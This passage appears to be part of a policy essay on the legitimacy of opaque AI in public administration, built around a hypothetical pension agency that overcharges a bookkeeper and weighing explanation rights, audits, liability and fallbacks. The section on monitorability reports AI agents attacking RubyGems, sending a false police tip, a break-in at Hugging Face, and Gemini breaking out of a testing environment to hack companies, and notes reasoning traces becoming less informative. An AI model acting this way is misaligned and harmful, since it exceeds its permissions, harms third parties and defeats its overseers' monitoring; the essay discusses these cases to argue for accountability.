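*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate when it leads to violations of the public's rights, but not by itself. For example, the agency may be unable to hear the bookkeeper's appeal because nobody knows what she would be appealing against. The paper adds that algorithms don't seem to have the relevant duties to the public. But the agency has them, and it chose to use the system.

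### What the bookkeeper could do with an explanation

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's need to look after their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. This includes being able to influence the rules, adjust one's behaviour to them, and get mistakes corrected. She thinks these abilities matter most in institutions that have power over people who can't avoid them, such as the national pension fund, which the bookkeeper can't leave.

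A causal explanation would tell her what generally leads to the result she wants. If the agency said that people who agree to retire two years later usually pay less, she could plan accordingly. She would also need to know the rule behind her rate and the main reasons for it. If she learned that roofers pay more because they tend to retire early, she might discover that the agency had listed her as a roofer because she keeps the books for a roofing firm. She could also argue that charging roofers more is unfair.

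Evidence that something is wrong may not be enough for a person to challenge a decision. Vredenburgh describes an American who applied for several jobs he was qualified for and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with the same information wouldn't have known they had grounds to complain.

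Vredenburgh also considers the objection that no affordable explanation would be useful, because a simple one may leave out what matters and one written for each person may be too expensive. She answers that institutions can describe their rules at a high level and that people should have free help from experts. Danaher's worry about experts is weaker here, because an adviser who works for the bookkeeper, as a legal-aid lawyer would, has no power over her.

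For an opaque system, Vredenburgh suggests building a simpler model with explicit rules and checking that its results match. This could still mislead many people. If a simple rule reproduced the pension system's rate for 95% of two million contributors, the other 100,000 would receive an explanation that doesn't lead to the rate they pay, and Vredenburgh herself says that false explanations are useless or harmful. The agency could compare the rule with the system in every case and pass the mismatches to its staff. If each mismatch took an hour, handling them all would take about 60 full-time employees a year.

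### Whether good results are enough

An instrumentalist would judge the fund by its results and say that people are safe enough if they can dismiss whoever produces bad ones. Voters already judge governments this way without following the treasury's calculations. In *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems.

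This argument is persuasive for the forestry sale, because a pensioner gains little from knowing why the fund sold its forests if it can pay her, and the reasons might only confuse her.

This argument is less persuasive in the bookkeeper's case. If the system overcharges one contributor in 200, it wrongs 10,000 people, but the extra money makes the fund's accounts look better. An instrumentalist can reply that overcharging is also a bad outcome and the agency should count it, but the agency would have to find the mistakes first. The bookkeeper knows she has never worked on a roof, so if somebody told her which facts had determined her rate, she could report the mistake at no cost to the agency. So even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want explanations.

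The power to dismiss is also weaker than it seems. Voters can remove the minister, and the minister can remove the agency's director, but neither change alters the system's weights. The agency would need a replacement before it could dismiss the system, and after fifteen years its own staff could no longer do the work. People who had also lost their bargaining power might vote for a change that nobody had to carry out. Even where dismissal works, it is an extreme response to one wrong rate. The bookkeeper needs that rate corrected and may be happy with everything else the system does.

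### The remedies on offer

Existing and proposed remedies address different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it mainly gives people | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Right to an explanation | Some understanding of decisions about themselves | Legislators and courts |
| Outside audit | Verification by auditors | Legislators, or developers if it is voluntary |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Verification by evaluators | The laboratories |
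| Limits on AI that nobody can monitor | Evidence to use in verification | Rival developers, or their governments |
| Liability and insurance | Compensation, and a reason for operators to check | Legislators, courts and insurers |
| A working fallback | The power to withdraw | The operator and whoever funds it |

### Rights to an explanation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions come with safeguards, such as the right to have a person review the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Taylor notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

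The EU's Court of Justice has since strengthened these rights. In 2023 it held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025 it ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The court said she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It said a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

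Even an agency that can't interpret its system could run the bookkeeper's case again with her occupation corrected and see whether the rate falls to 9%. This would take almost no computing power and wouldn't require a less capable system. It would give her grounds for an appeal, although she still wouldn't know why the system treats occupations as it does.

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds a right to obtain from an AI system's operator "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects the person and is based on a high-risk system listed in an annex to the Act, such as one used in employment or access to essential services, though some listed systems are exempt.

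The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the amendments of July 2026 left the dates of obligations they did not address unchanged. But the amending law, as published on EUR-Lex, postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, so an operator could argue that nobody can use the right before then. Systems already in use on that date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their systems have not changed, so an agency like the imagined one could have until then.

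AlgoSoc doubts that Article 86 will have much practical effect, because it overlaps with the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC successfully campaigned for the right to explanation in Article 86. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it insists that explanations must be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively.

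Enforcement has barely begun. After the amendments appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that only five of the EU's 27 member states had given full notice of their official contact points for the Act: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Three more had given provisional notice.

Neither law would entitle the bookkeeper to an explanation of the forestry sale, because the sale was not a decision about a particular person. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it. On that view, the agency owes everyone an account of how it manages the fund, even if no individual can claim one.

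### Auditors and evaluators with access

Most people could not examine the system themselves, so they would need someone to do it for them. Outside audits, the approach associated with Illinois's SB 315, would give this job to people who don't work for the developer.

The EU's 2026 amendments do something similar. The European Commission's AI Office can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain it, inspect the company's premises and appoint independent auditors. A company that refuses may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the office is responsible for systems built by the same company or group as the general-purpose model they use, and for systems in the largest online platforms. If the agency built its own system on another firm's model, a national authority would normally be responsible.

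Auditors' methods would let them verify only some of what the system does, and their findings would also depend on what they were asked to check. An auditor who checked only whether the system followed the agency's instructions might pass a system that charged more to people who seldom appeal. The public would therefore need a say in what the audit covered. Who paid for the audit would also matter, because an auditor who wanted another contract from the developer would have a reason to be lenient.

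An evaluator who works inside a laboratory can examine a model before an agency depends on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Either company could withdraw its promise.

Even if evaluators have such access, the public may have to accept part of their judgement without seeing the evidence, as it did when Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's report. Embedded evaluators would also study the developer's model and might never see the instructions a pension agency later gave it.

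### Limits on AI that nobody can monitor

Auditors need something to examine, but models' written reasoning has become less informative, as OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra showed. O'Keefe and Winter's November 2026 case against AI that people can't scrutinise lists several incidents besides the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies.

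The false police tip shows why monitoring matters for accountability. If an agent's reasoning is readable, investigators may learn that it misunderstood a test, followed a careless instruction or was trying to distract somebody. Each finding would suggest that someone different was responsible. If investigators have only the message to the police, the developer and the operator can blame each other.

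A law based on this principle would need a threshold for monitorability and an agreed way to measure it. The law would preserve evidence, but readable text can leave out the reasoning that mattered, so people would still have to test the system in other ways.

Choosing a system that people can monitor might also cost money. Suppose it earns the pension fund 0.1 percentage points less a year than one they can't. On a fund of $100 billion, that is $100 million a year. The agency would break even if monitoring gave it a 1-in-200 chance each year of preventing a $20 billion loss. Nobody knows the real probability, so the decision would depend partly on how much risk the public was willing to take with its pensions.

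A developer that accepted such a limit alone could lose customers to its competitors, so the leading companies or their governments would have to agree to it together. The subject is already sensitive at OpenAI. Webtekno reports that three researchers the company dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, have called for chain-of-thought monitoring to be preserved. OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking company policy and sharing sensitive information, and that the safety concerns they raised played no part. It also says it supports further work on monitoring.

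### Liability and insurance

Under strict liability, courts can make an operator pay for harm its system caused even if nobody can explain how, because the injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. An operator that expects to pay for all the damage has a reason to buy checks it would otherwise skip.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well it works for AI. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a pensioner whose fund had made bad investments.

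Insurance could spread the cost and give operators an early warning, since an insurer that distrusted a system would charge more to cover it. But insurers rely on their customers' losses being largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 200 pension funds, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 billion in a given year. It expects to pay $2 billion a year. If the losses are independent, reserves of $6 billion will cover the claims in more than 99 years out of 100. If every fund uses the same model and all 200 have their losses in the same year, the expected payment is still $2 billion a year, but the insurer would need $200 billion in the year it happened.

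Few insurers could hold that much, so the state would probably bear part of the loss. Liability also comes too late for some people. If the damage takes thirty years to appear, the developer may no longer exist, and the pensioners may be too old to earn the money back.

### Paying for a fallback

An operator can remain able to stop using a system it doesn't understand at all, as long as somebody else can do the work. The pension agency might employ analysts who practise regularly to keep up their skills. An older model with more readable reasoning could help them, although it might be less capable and could share some of the newer system's faults.

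The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires many financial firms, including banks, insurers and many occupational pension funds, to plan for leaving outside technology suppliers they depend on for important functions. The plan must be tested, and it can involve either moving to another supplier or bringing the work back in-house. A pension fund that planned to move to another AI supplier would satisfy much of the rule's purpose but would still have nobody who could manage without AI.

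It would be cheap for a large fund to keep people who could take over if its AI system were withdrawn. Forty analysts at $150,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or 0.006% of a $100 billion fund. If they could prevent a $2 billion loss in an unplanned withdrawal, employing them would be worthwhile as long as the chance of such a withdrawal was more than 0.3% a year. For a small charity or a village clinic, the same arrangement could cost more than the AI system saves, so small operators would probably have to share a fallback.

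The treasury would have to agree to pay for staff who seemed unnecessary in most years. In those years, the staff could handle appeals. One of them could work out the bookkeeper's contribution by hand from the agency's published rules, and if the answer came to 9%, the agency would have to justify the other 2% or refund it.
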